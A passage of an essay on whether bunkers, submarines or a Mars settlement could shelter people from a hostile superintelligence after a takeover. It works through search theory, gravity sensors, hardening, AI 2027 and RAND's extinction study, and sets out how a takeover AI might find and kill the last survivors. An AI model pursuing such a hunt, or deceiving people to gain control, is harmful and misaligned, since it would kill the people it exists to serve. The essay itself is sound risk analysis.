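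### Records that exist before any search

Rescue services try to search as little as possible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) tells coordinators to investigate vigorously from the first alert, because a good clue can greatly reduce the area they have to cover. Archaeologists found Troy this way more than 3,000 years after the war Homer described, by studying old writings and the region's geology before they dug.

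Builders of a refuge apply for permits, hire contractors and order blast doors, air filters and large amounts of food. Suppose they excavate 8,000 cubic metres of living space for 150 people. Broken rock takes up perhaps half as much room again, so they must dispose of about 12,000 cubic metres of rubble, or a thousand truckloads. Satellite images of the excavation stay in archives long after grass has covered the rubble. Residents leave a trace too. Under Jebari's plan, each group would live underground for about a year, so 150 phones would go offline together, and another 150 would go offline when the first group returned.

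The United States government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia, and the project left clues of nearly every kind. Construction took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* reports that from late 1958 the neighbours saw an enormous hole, daily deliveries of concrete, huge steel doors and 110 urinals. Within weeks, many of them knew that the hotel's new wing would hold more than guest rooms. The earth from the hole went into an extension of the local airport. Robert Conte, who became the hotel's historian in 1978, wondered why a three-storey building had taken three years to build, and why outside contractors looked after the televisions when the hotel employed its own electricians and plumbers.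 The contractors worked for a dummy company whose staff maintained the bunker.

The secret still lasted for more than three decades. The hotel was by far the largest employer in the area, and local families did not discuss the bunker with outsiders. Most politicians knew less about it than local people did. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reported a joint statement in which congressional leaders said that very few people in Congress or the executive branch had known of the programme.

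Early in 1992 an anonymous source tipped off the reporter Ted Gup about the bunker. According to the Deseret News article *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*, he asked for a room in the new wing, which no guest ever did, and the hotel promptly looked into his background. His article appeared in the *Washington Post*'s magazine on 31 May 1992, two days after the rival *Washington Times* had printed a shorter one. Newspapers from the time confirm the 1992 date, though Beckstead gives 1993. The government shut the bunker down in 1995. Congressional leaders explained that the site was fixed and could not withstand a direct nuclear blast, so it had always depended on secrecy. That vulnerability fits the Federation of American Scientists' figure of 20 feet below ground much better than Smithsonian magazine's 720 feet.

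For over thirty years, people saw the evidence and chose not to pass it on. An AI with access to the invoices, freight records and payrolls could have found the Greenbrier bunker without anyone talking, but only if those documents were in a form it could read, and in 1958 most were on paper. A war could also destroy such records, and builders who paid cash and kept no files would leave fewer of them. We can't infer from the Greenbrier how often secrecy succeeds, because nobody can count the bunkers that remain secret. Beckstead takes the case as a sign that there may be others.

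Information that people gather for harmless reasons can also later serve someone else's purpose. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, a hobbyist named Carter mapped the tunnels under Washington and put the maps online, where local history enthusiasts enjoyed them. In early 2021 he discovered that people planning the attack on the Capitol had marked routes in and out on his maps.

Isolated peoples hire no contractors and file no permits that could reveal them. But Beckstead notes that some writers dispute the word "uncontacted" because outsiders have generally met these groups at least once. An advocacy organisation has estimated their number, so someone probably knows roughly where they live. They also live on the surface, and few of them probably built their homes to be hidden from overhead cameras.

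### What an occupied refuge gives off

Nearly all the energy that people use in a refuge ends up as heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so 150 people produce 15 kilowatts from body heat alone. If that heat could leave the 8,000-cubic-metre chamber only through solid granite, it would eventually warm the walls by about 30 °C. Indoor farming would add far more heat. If 1% of a farm's electricity ends up as food, feeding 150 people takes about 1.5 megawatts, a hundred times their body heat. The chamber's bare walls could not carry that much heat away at any temperature the residents would survive.

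So the residents have to move the heat somewhere else. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* lists surface water, groundwater, ice and long pipes in the surrounding rock as possible ways to cool a reactor on land. Warm water that reaches a stream could show up in a thermal image. Long pipes hide the heat better because they spread it thinly, and heat takes decades to travel through a hundred metres of rock. But they also require more drilling, which produces more rubble.

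A refuge that draws in outside air must release warm, damp air rich in carbon dioxide, while a sealed one needs machinery to clean its air, which adds to the heat it gives off. Pumps and fans make noise that travels through the ground. Radio transmissions are the easiest signature to remove, because people can listen without transmitting, but then they can't tell anyone that they are alive.

Some of these signals are intermittent. In *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals*, Brintzenhofe observes that almost every type of target emits at least one such signal, and he derives a way to calculate how well a passive detector would pick it up. One example is the sound of a door that opens once a month. A passing drone would probably miss it, but a microphone left nearby for a year would have twelve chances to detect it.

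Background activity also helps hide a refuge. The Greenbrier bunker sat beneath a working hotel, where a delivery truck or a warm exhaust vent would not seem unusual. If a catastrophe killed or removed everyone on the surface, that cover would be gone, and a warm vent in an empty valley would be conspicuous. An AI's factories might replace some of the background activity, but the AI would know what they were doing.

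### Sweeping the planet

If records and obvious signatures lead nowhere, a searcher can sweep the land at random. B. O. Koopman, whose work grew out of the United States Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, derived the standard formula for the chance of success:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

A is the area to search, t is the time spent searching and v is the searcher's speed. W is the *sweep width*, the width of the strip that the sensor effectively covers. It depends on the sensor's reliability as well as its range, so a sensor that detects half the objects within two kilometres has the same W as one that detects every object within one. Multiplying W, v and t gives the total area swept, counting repeat sweeps. Dividing that by A gives the *coverage*, the average number of times the searcher has swept each patch.

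The exponential comes from the chance of missing every time. The U.S. Coast Guard derives it by cutting the searcher's path, of length L = vt, into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area WL/n, so it misses a motionless target with probability 1 − WL/(nA). If the pieces lie at random and independently of each other, the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − WL/(nA))^n

which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows.

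Suppose an AI sends out 10,000 drones that each sweep a strip 1 km wide at 100 km/h. Together they sweep a million square kilometres an hour. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so they reach a coverage of 1 after 149 hours, or about 6 days, which gives them a 63% chance of finding a given refuge. They reach 95% in about 19 days. If a drone that passes over a refuge notices it only one time in a hundred, the effective sweep width falls from a kilometre to ten metres, and reaching 95% takes about five years. If records had narrowed the search to 1% of the land, reaching 95% would take about 19 days even with these poor sensors.

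An AI could fly its drones in parallel lanes instead of searching at random. With perfect sensors, they would cover all the land once in those first 6 days and miss nothing. The Coast Guard uses the random-search formula as a baseline for comparison and as a reasonable estimate for real searches, where errors and distractions disrupt the pattern.

Human searchers improve on both methods by starting with the most likely places. They divide the map into cells, estimate the probability that the target is in each one, and lower that probability when a search of the cell finds nothing. Metron's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft, Ships, and People* credits this approach with finding the lost submarine USS *Scorpion* and the wreckage of Air France Flight 447. A hider can respond by choosing an unlikely place, and Hohzaki reviews a branch of search theory that treats searcher and target as opponents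 in a game. Placing a refuge entirely at random would make the map of likely places useless, but builders want stable rock, water and a road, so some places remain more likely than others.

### Where the formula breaks down

Koopman's assumptions cannot strictly hold. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, points out that they require even the shortest pieces of the searcher's path to be independent of each other. The searcher would have to jump from place to place, which no vehicle can do. Shubert modelled a searcher that wanders back and forth along a line, repeatedly crossing its own track. The average time to find a motionless target then grows roughly with the square of the line's length, rather than in proportion to the length as in Koopman's formula. An AI can avoid this slowdown by telling its drones where to fly, so it offers people in hiding little protection.

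The formula's assumption about the sensors can fail in a way that helps the residents more. In the five-year search, the drones pass over each spot about 300 times, and the formula gives each pass an independent 1% chance of detecting a refuge there. Suppose instead that one refuge in a hundred has a leaking vent that any drone would see, and the other 99 show nothing. The average detection rate per pass is still 1%, but the drones would find the leaking refuge within weeks and would never find the others. A refuge with no signature has a sweep width of zero, so P stays at zero however long the search lasts.

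*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that the true chance of detecting a motionless target under an optimal search plan approaches 100% as search time grows without limit. This holds only if searching the right place has some chance of detecting the target. Whether a refuge can stay hidden therefore depends on whether anyone can build one that a given sensor cannot detect, and some experimental evidence bears on this.

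### Measuring a hole in the ground

Gravity is useful to a searcher because no wall can block it. An empty room weighs less than the rock it replaced, so gravity is slightly weaker just above it. Vibrations in the ground usually swamp such a small effect. *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this problem, which is to drop two clouds of very cold atoms, one a metre above the other, and use lasers to measure the difference between their falls. Vibration affects both clouds alike, so it cancels out.

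Researchers tested a gravity sensor above a utility tunnel, 2 metres wide and 2 metres high, that ran under a road between two large buildings. They took readings every half metre along an 8.5-metre line and detected the tunnel with a signal eight times the noise. They located its centre to within 19 centimetres horizontally. However, they already knew the tunnel was there, and they used building plans and ground-penetrating radar to predict the readings. They expected a peak signal of 150 eötvös (E), a unit that measures how quickly gravity changes from one place to the next. The sensor needed up to ten minutes to reduce its uncertainty to 20 E.

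*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a suspected air-raid tunnel in China. The researchers had noticed an underground entrance in a small wood behind their institute, so they put a gravity sensor in a minivan and took measurements along a 16-metre line. The readings dipped in two places, instead of the one expected from a tunnel. When the researchers got permission to go inside, they found a basement room next to a water reservoir, both about half a metre below the surface. They had estimated from above ground that the water was 1.81 metres deep, and it was 1.85. A light wind was enough to rock the van and interrupt the work, and levelling the sensor took up to five minutes at some points.

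A refuge would be much deeper, and the signal from a compact chamber falls with the cube of the distance. The 8,000-cubic-metre chamber would produce about 3 E if its centre were 100 metres below the sensor in ordinary rock. Zhang and colleagues' sensor could resolve 0.5 E after about two hours in the laboratory. But in the wood, two readings taken at the same point on different days differed by nearly 15 E on average, which would mask the chamber's signal.

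If an AI could get laboratory performance in the field and took a two-hour reading every 100 metres over all the Earth's land, the survey would take one sensor about 3.3 million years, or a million sensors a little over three years. It would also detect every cave and old mine of similar size. Airborne surveys are faster but much less precise. *Advances in Portable Atom Interferometry-Based Gravity Sensing* describes one over Iceland with errors of 1.7 to 3.9 milligals (a milligal is about a millionth of normal gravity). The rooms in the wood produced an anomaly of only 0.15 milligals at ground level. NASA plans to test a quantum gravity sensor in orbit no earlier than 2030, according to *Quantum sensing for NASA science missions*, for uses such as tracking ice and groundwater. From 300 kilometres up, the chamber's signal would be about a ten-billionth of an eötvös.

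With today's instruments, gravity measurements are better for checking a suspicious site than for finding one, but that may change. Stray and colleagues expected sensitivity to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 within five to ten years. Random noise falls with the square root of measuring time, so a tenfold improvement would cut each two-hour reading to just over a minute. A superintelligence would presumably also build better sensors than physicists had in 2025.

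### Submarines

Submarines avoid several of these problems. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* notes that navies design them to hide, that they can move, and that the sea carries away their reactors' heat. Its rough estimate is that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment. Submarines also need no excavation. Seawater blocks radio and most light, so hunters rely heavily on sound.

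By Koopman's formula, 10,000 underwater drones, each sweeping a strip 1 km wide at 10 km/h, would need about five months to reach a 63% chance of finding a given submarine in the world's roughly 361 million square kilometres of ocean, and fifteen months to reach 95%. A submarine on a 90-day patrol would have a 55% chance of finishing it undetected, so about 19 to 39 of the 35 to 70 at sea would do so. These results depend on an invented sweep width, since navies keep the real ones secret. The formula also doesn't account for submarines moving into water the drones have just searched, or hearing the drones coming and leaving.

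A submarine has to come up for food eventually, so an AI could watch the ports and coasts instead of the open sea. It would also know how many submarines to expect, because navies keep count of them.

A submarine that served only as a refuge would probably be easier to find than a military one. According to the paper, the cheapest option is to refit a submarine that a navy has retired, perhaps because it was too noisy. It could sit still in deep water near its port to spare its engines. The paper also suggests painting it yellow and having it send out a constant acoustic signal, so that nobody mistakes it for a warship, with a switch to turn the signal off. These ideas are sensible for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but the paper does not claim they would help against a malicious superintelligence, which it classes as overkill.

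### How far deception could help

Searchers who find something odd still have to identify it. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes detection from recognition, and gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose radar picks up ships as well as icebergs. Its operators have to work out each object's course and speed to tell them apart. People in hiding can make recognition harder by building decoys or by making a refuge look like something else.

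Decoys work well against an enemy who is short of time or weapons. A country planning a surprise attack on another's nuclear missiles has to find nearly all of them at once, because any it misses could be fired back, so a few hours of confusion might deter it. People in a refuge usually can't retaliate, so an AI could inspect suspicious sites one at a time for as long as it liked.

Suppose the AI's sensors raise a false alarm on one in every thousand square kilometres of the Earth's land. It would then have 149,000 sites to check. If each inspection takes a drone a full day, 10,000 drones would finish in about 15 days. To occupy them for another year, the refuge builders would need 3.65 million decoys that each take a full day to rule out. Fake paperwork is much cheaper than a fake bunker, but an AI with archived satellite images could see that nobody had dug at the listed address.

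AI can help hiders as well as searchers, by inventing records, faking sensor readings and planning decoys. Between two militaries with comparable AI systems, deception might improve faster than detection, since the hider only has to create doubt, which the searcher must then resolve. Survivors of a full takeover would have far weaker tools than their opponent, and probably no AI of their own. They could prepare some deceptions while they still had AI to help them, but they could not adapt them afterwards.

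A cleverer deception would give the searcher a reason to stop. Refuge builders might prepare a decoy site that was meant to be found, in the hope that the AI would take it for the only one. Something similar happened by accident at the Greenbrier, where most local people who had worked out that there was a bunker assumed it was for the president, so the staff could truthfully deny that they were hiding a presidential shelter. A decoy might work on an AI for which each further search was barely worth the effort, but an AI that took tiny chances of a future rival seriously would keep looking even after finding ten refuges.

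Poor evidence also limits what any intelligence can work out. Stray and colleagues could only place their tunnel's centre between 1.3 and 4.2 metres down, because a small, shallow hole and a larger, deeper one produce similar gravity readings. More analysis of the same readings would not settle the depth. An AI that had lost the construction records and had only faint, ambiguous signals would face the same limit. But Stray and colleagues could have settled the question by digging, and an AI that controlled the surface could dig wherever it was unsure. Poor evidence would slow it down, but would stop it only if it had no reason to dig in one place rather than another.

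Very few refuges could meet that standard. The best candidate would be small, so that digging it left little rubble, and deep in rock that already had many natural cavities. Its builders would have told no one and bought nothing unusual. It would have no reactor or indoor farm, because their heat could be detected, so its residents would live on supplies they had carried in.

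## Whether an AI could reach and kill everyone

An AI that has found a refuge still has to reach the people inside. The two things that might stop it are distance and *hardening*, which means building a structure to withstand attack.

### What hardening can do

Engineers design a shelter's doors to withstand a certain pressure and its air, water and food to last a certain number of days. A blast that raises the air pressure by one atmosphere pushes on a two-square-metre door with a force of about 20 tonnes. Builders choose a door's rating by estimating how likely a blast is to exceed it. Suppose that in a nuclear war a door has a 10% chance of meeting more than one atmosphere of blast pressure and a 2% chance of meeting more than three. Raising its rating from one atmosphere to three then removes four-fifths of the risk that a blast exceeds the rating.

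An attacker that knows a blast door's pressure rating can plan a blast that exceeds it. A stronger door, such as one rated for three atmospheres, helps only if the attacker can't produce that much pressure or decides it isn't worth the effort. The Greenbrier bunker depended on secrecy for this reason.

The AI could also attack a refuge without breaking through its walls. Even a chamber in solid granite needs openings to bring in air, remove heat and let people out. Blocking the exits would be enough to defeat the refuge's purpose, because people who can never leave cannot help anyone recover. The AI could also post a guard and wait for the food to run out.

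A deeper bunker has more rock above it, but its residents depend more on machinery. In most places rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so the walls of a chamber 1.5 km down would be close to 50°C. The residents would die if their cooling failed. Depth also gives limited protection against an opponent that controls the surface and can dig. At ten metres a day, its machines would reach a chamber 300 metres down in a month.

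Hardening a refuge increases the resources needed to attack it, which matters to an AI that weighs those resources against the danger survivors pose. In the earlier worked case, searching the planet took about nine hours of the AI's total output. An AI that cared about the next 3,000 years stood to lose about 13 hours of output if it left the survivors alone. If breaking into their refuges took another five hours of output, it would do better not to attack. But an AI that cared about the next billion years stood to lose 500 years of output, and no refuge could be hardened enough to make an attack take that much.

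Large numbers of shelters also make the task harder, though not by much. Switzerland has more than 300,000 shelters, most of them private and in residential buildings. At one shelter a day each, 10,000 machines would get through all of them in little more than a month.

### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, contains a well-known description of an AI killing people in refuges, though it takes up only part of one sentence. In one of the scenario's two endings, "race," the United States refuses to slow down because China is only a few months behind, and each country's AI turns out to be misaligned. The two AIs strike a deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve them. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and kills most of them within hours with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors,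 such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines."

The scenario explains why the AI has so many machines, but not how the drones find the bunkers or get into them. By the end of 2028, special economic zones run by AI are producing a million robots a month. The scenario estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year even without human trade. At that rate it would make roughly 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or one for every five square kilometres of land. Most would presumably be building factories, but if only one in a thousand joined the hunt, that would be 30,000, three times the number of drones in the planetary search worked through earlier. Consensus-1 can reach everyone because it waits until people have let it build machines all over the world.

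This is not evidence that a real AI could do the same, because the story assumes that survivors are easy to kill. *AI 2027* says it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. It describes its account of the AI's strategy as a guess, because the AI is more capable than its writers, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. An amateur can predict that the better player will win because both sides start with equal pieces and skill decides the game, but getting into a mine also depends on rock, distance and the number of machines available. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) disputes an earlier step, asking what would happen if both sides had advanced AI.

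### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, have studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, starts from the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team then tried to disprove this. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, and did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

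RAND found that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. RAND also doubts that an AI could start such a war at present. It credits strict safeguards in the systems that control the weapons, but warns that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision to launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

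The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health examined 17 threats and concluded that two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, have "extinction potential" this century, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* describes the likelihood of both as low. The commission stresses that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. This is a good reason to expect enormous numbers of deaths but a weaker one to expect extinction, because a famine can affect every region without killing everyone in any of them. People with several years of food in a bunker would be among the more likely survivors.

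Disease was harder for RAND to assess. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that an attacker could probably get lethality close to 100%, but the disease would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it. An AI would then need to infect or kill these people in some other way. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to its report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

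The clearest challenge to the hypothesis was extreme heating, which would leave people nowhere on Earth to live, so the attacker would not need to find anyone. RAND calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

From these cases the team derived four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone;
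- control of the physical systems that could do it;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last matters particularly for refuges. If an AI depends on power stations that people run, a pandemic that kills the operators also shuts down the AI, and whoever is still in a bunker survives. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would probably fail in this way.

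### An AI with no deadline

RAND's analysis starts with a world that people still run, so the AI has to hide what it is doing and kill people while it is still vulnerable to them. Neither constraint applies after a full takeover, because the AI by definition controls the physical systems and nobody who could stop it is left to deceive. It also has no deadline, so it does not need to kill everyone in a single blow and can take centuries to kill the last survivors.

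Taking control is also much easier than killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered within a day. The Dutch had already been fighting for four days, and the threat of more bombing mattered as much as the deaths. Still, Germany gained control of nine million people after killing only a small fraction of them.

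Suppose, for illustration, that 800,000 people survive the initial disaster, scattered around the world, and that their numbers would grow by 2% a year if undisturbed. An AI that killed 10% of them each year would reduce them to one person in about 160 years. At 3% a year, this would take about 1,300 years. Below about 2% a year, the survivors would multiply faster than the AI killed them. Killing this slowly would be hopeless in a war, but it could be enough for an AI that already controls the world.

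This model assumes that everybody is equally easy to reach. In reality the AI would kill the most exposed people first and then make slower progress. If 8,000 of the 800,000 live somewhere it can never reach, they will survive however long it keeps trying. But that condition is hard to meet, because the AI can build better machines each decade to get through the same granite wall. The residents could dig further, but only with hand tools and stored fuel.

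RAND partly accepts this point. Its report says that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a reduced population could face a high risk of extinction because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about the AI's starting position. RAND considers an AI that starts in today's world and must cause extinction by one of three known routes. The argument from unlimited time concerns an AI that has already taken over and can use any means, including some nobody has thought of.

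The second assumption applies to someone in a bunker after a full takeover, and in that case RAND's doubts are little reason for hope. They are a better reason if the AI attacks early, before it can run power stations and chip factories with robots alone, so RAND's fourth requirement is the most important. *AI 2027* meets it by having people help build the robot economy first, and meets the third by having the AI spend two years winning over officials and voters. Nobody has shown that a real AI would wait that long, or that its machines would keep running for the 160 years that the slow hunt takes. An industrial system that could rebuild all its own parts would probably last that long, but no such system exists yet.

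Human history contains a rough precedent for a more capable species killing off others. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) looks for past cases that might indicate what superhuman AI would do, including the share of megafauna (very large animals) that died out soon after humans arrived. Mammoths died out even though hunters had no plan to exterminate them and no way to search for the last survivors. Rats, which are small, breed quickly and live off human waste, have survived centuries of people trying to kill them. Humans are large and breed slowly, like mammoths, but they can build bunkers.

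### Five thousand survivors

Forecasters made an argument much like RAND's in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they and specialists estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who wrote that the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing all but 5,000 humans is "incredibly difficult". Large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and some could survive a nuclear or biological attack even if an AI directed it. An AI might leave the survivors alone, since they would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation.

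The figure of 5,000 comes from the tournament, which defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Out of 8 billion, that means killing all but one person in 1.6 million. This would be extremely hard to do in a single event, but less so if the AI can try repeatedly. If each attempt kills 99% of the people who remain, the first leaves 80 million, the second 800,000, the third 8,000 and the fourth 80. As with the slow hunt, later attempts would probably be less effective, because the people who survive the first are often the hardest to reach. The AI would have to change its methods as it went.

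The definition also fits refuges badly. Jebari's underground site would hold about 150 people. If 33 such sites survived and everyone else died, the 4,950 people left would count as extinction under the tournament's definition. Hanson assumed that a hundred people living close together would be enough, so he would count each site as a success. A forecast of extinction under this definition therefore includes some worlds in which refuges worked as intended.

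The forecasters also don't claim that the survivors would rebuild. Their argument depends on people in remote places staying too weak to matter, which would defeat the purpose of a refuge. AISafety.info replies that even survivors the AI ignores would still face the side effects of its industry. The site accepts that people could survive if someone stopped the AI partway through its takeover, or if the AI cared about them slightly.

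More recent estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Vermeer (2025) says forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, and Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. These are individual judgements, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It adds that some people who give a figure for "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

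Even a precise estimate of extinction would reveal little about refuges unless it came in two parts. If we consider only takeovers, the chance of extinction is

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given a takeover)

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might think a takeover has a 2% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, or that it has a 20% chance of happening and would kill everyone one time in ten. Refuges look hopeless in the first case but might seem promising in the second, unless the survivors are people the AI never tried to kill.

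### The deep sea and Mars

Remote places have traditionally protected people from armies because soldiers need food, warmth and air. An AI's robots would need only power and spare parts to cross Antarctica or wait outside a mine for a year, so remoteness would slow them much less than it would slow a human army.

The deep sea is an extreme case of this. It hides people better than it would protect them once something found them. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth, so at the ocean's average depth of roughly 3,700 metres a hull must resist about 370 atmospheres even when nothing is attacking it. Most of its strength would go to keeping the water out, and a small failure would kill everyone inside. An uncrewed vehicle is easier to build for such depths because it has no large air-filled cabin to protect.

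Mars is further away, and Elon Musk has promoted a settlement there as insurance against disasters on Earth. In 2012 he discussed the idea with Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who was visiting Musk's rocket factory. According to a New York Times account that Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk was reportedly speechless, and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind. *The Control Key*, which quotes Hassabis about the visit, says he told Musk to add artificial intelligence to his list of threats. Both accounts retell a private conversation, so the exact words are uncertain.

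Hassabis's point is sound whatever his exact words were. A settlement on Mars would be safe from a pandemic or nuclear winter on Earth, because neither can cross space on its own. But a spacecraft that takes people to Mars in six to nine months could also take robots, which would not need food or air. An AI might not have to send anything physical. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and if settlers relied on networked computers to make their oxygen, an attacker on Earth could take control of those computers.

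The settlers would also struggle to hide. If 150 of them grew their food indoors under electric light, they would give off about 1.5 megawatts of heat, as much as the underground farm considered earlier, on an otherwise uninhabited planet that averages around −60°C. Until they could make every spare part themselves, an AI could defeat them by stopping the supply ships. A self-sufficient settlement would not have this weakness, but its industry could one day build a rival AI.

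Leaving the solar system would put the fugitives further away, but an AI could chase their heavy ship with a much lighter, faster probe. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a probe with a thousandth of the ship's mass could travel about 32 times as fast on the same energy. For example, if the ship left at 1% of the speed of light and the AI launched the probe a hundred years later, the probe would catch up in a little over three years. This calculation ignores engine design and assumes that the AI knows where the ship is going. Fugitives who left before the AI existed, and kept no record of their course, would be much harder to follow.

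## How long stores last against a threat that does not end

Even if an AI never finds a refuge or cannot get into it, the people inside still have to eat and breathe. If their supplies run out while the AI is still dangerous, hiding has only delayed their deaths.

### What existing shelters hold

Beckstead says Switzerland's communal bunkers hold 4.5 months of food and basic fuel, apparently based on a 2011 Wall Street Journal article. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, people could technically stay inside for weeks at a time, but current plans assume only repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. The law requires owners to provide bunk beds and dry toilets. Residents are responsible for their own food, and the government advises them to keep a week's supply and nine litres of water per person. In its *Stratégie globale concernant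 les ouvrages de protection* (2025), the office accepts that extreme danger could require stays of weeks or months, but expects people to go in only when an attack is imminent.

The 4.5-month figure may actually refer to Switzerland's national reserves. *Range of compulsory stocks*, from the Swiss Federal Office for National Economic Supply, lists 4.5 months for petrol, diesel and heating oil, and two to four months for food. These reserves are meant for the whole country, and someone sealed in a bunker could not reach them.

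The Sonnenberg bunker in Lucerne, one of the largest Swiss bunker projects, dates from the 1970s and was meant for 20,000 people. According to NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*, it had only enough generator fuel for two weeks, and its guide says the food and water would have run out by then too. That was a sensible choice for a nuclear war, because fallout loses about nine-tenths of its radiation each time its age increases sevenfold. After two weeks, the radiation is roughly a thousandth of what it was an hour after the explosion.

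Radius Engineering claims that its private shelters can protect people for six months to five years, and Vivos planned for a year of food. Both companies sell shelters, so they have a reason to overstate these figures. The evidence for nuclear submarines is better because navies use them constantly. The United States Navy says its crews can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* gives about three months as the longest stay on record.

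A refuge that produced its own food and air could in principle last much longer, but people have little experience of living in one. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. The oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in.

### Five years in a submarine

The submarine paper also estimates how long a converted vessel could last. An Ohio-class submarine, the largest type in the United States Navy, has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles that weigh 59 tonnes each. Without the missiles, it could carry the same weight in supplies:

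24 × 59 t = 1,416 t

If each person uses 5 kg a day, the crew uses 775 kg a day, and the supplies last

1,416,000 kg / 775 kg per day ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. The allowance of 5 kg is generous. NASA's rations weigh 1.7 kg a day, and the rest covers medicine, clothing, spare parts and the like. At 2.5 kg a day the supplies would last ten years. A person could get 2,100 kilocalories a day from 600 grams of dry rice, and on rice alone the crew could in theory eat for almost 42 years.

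However, the estimate is based only on weight, and space might run out first. A Trident II missile is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, and most of it is dense solid fuel. If packed supplies weigh 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, the space 24 missiles take up would hold about 900 tonnes, enough for a little over three years at 5 kg per person a day.

Extra food would be of limited use because the submarine itself wears out. Seawater corrodes the hull and marine life grows on it, so navies bring submarines into port every few years for an overhaul. The paper estimates that a submarine could last about five years without an overhaul, even though its reactor could run for 15 to 20. The crew also needs chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and several years' supply would weigh many tonnes. Spare parts and a metal 3D printer might extend the limit, but the refuge would still fail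 once an essential component broke that nobody on board could repair or replace.

The people in a refuge may break down mentally before their equipment fails. Navies select crews carefully and rotate them about every three months, and according to the paper, there are no known cases of mass psychosis on board. But those crews expected to go home. After a catastrophe, nobody would relieve the crew, and most of their relatives would be dead.

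For the more distant future, the paper describes a hypothetical "ark", a submarine perhaps 20 times larger than any yet built, which could keep thousands of people alive for 10 to 100 years. It would take decades to build and might cost up to $100 billion. Whether a century of survival would be worth that much depends on how the danger outside changes in that time.

### Dangers that fade and dangers that persist

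A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something destroys a refuge, given that the refuge has survived so far. To find the chance of surviving a whole period, add up the hazard rate over the period to get a total H. The chance of survival is then

S = exp(−H)

The exponential arises for the same reason as in the search formula. The residents must escape destruction in every short interval, so their overall chance of escape is the product of their chances in each interval.

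Suppose, for illustration, that a blind hazard destroys refuges at a rate of 50% a year at first and then fades with a time constant of two years, meaning that the rate falls to 37% of its previous value every two years. After t years the rate is

h(t) = 0.5 × exp(−t/2)

Over all future time, the cumulative hazard H comes to 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the chance that a refuge survives for good is exp(−1), or about 37%. If an AI instead hunts for refuges and destroys them at a constant rate of 5% a year, H grows by 0.05 every year without limit.

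| Time since the disaster | Chance of survival, fading hazard | Chance of survival, constant hazard |
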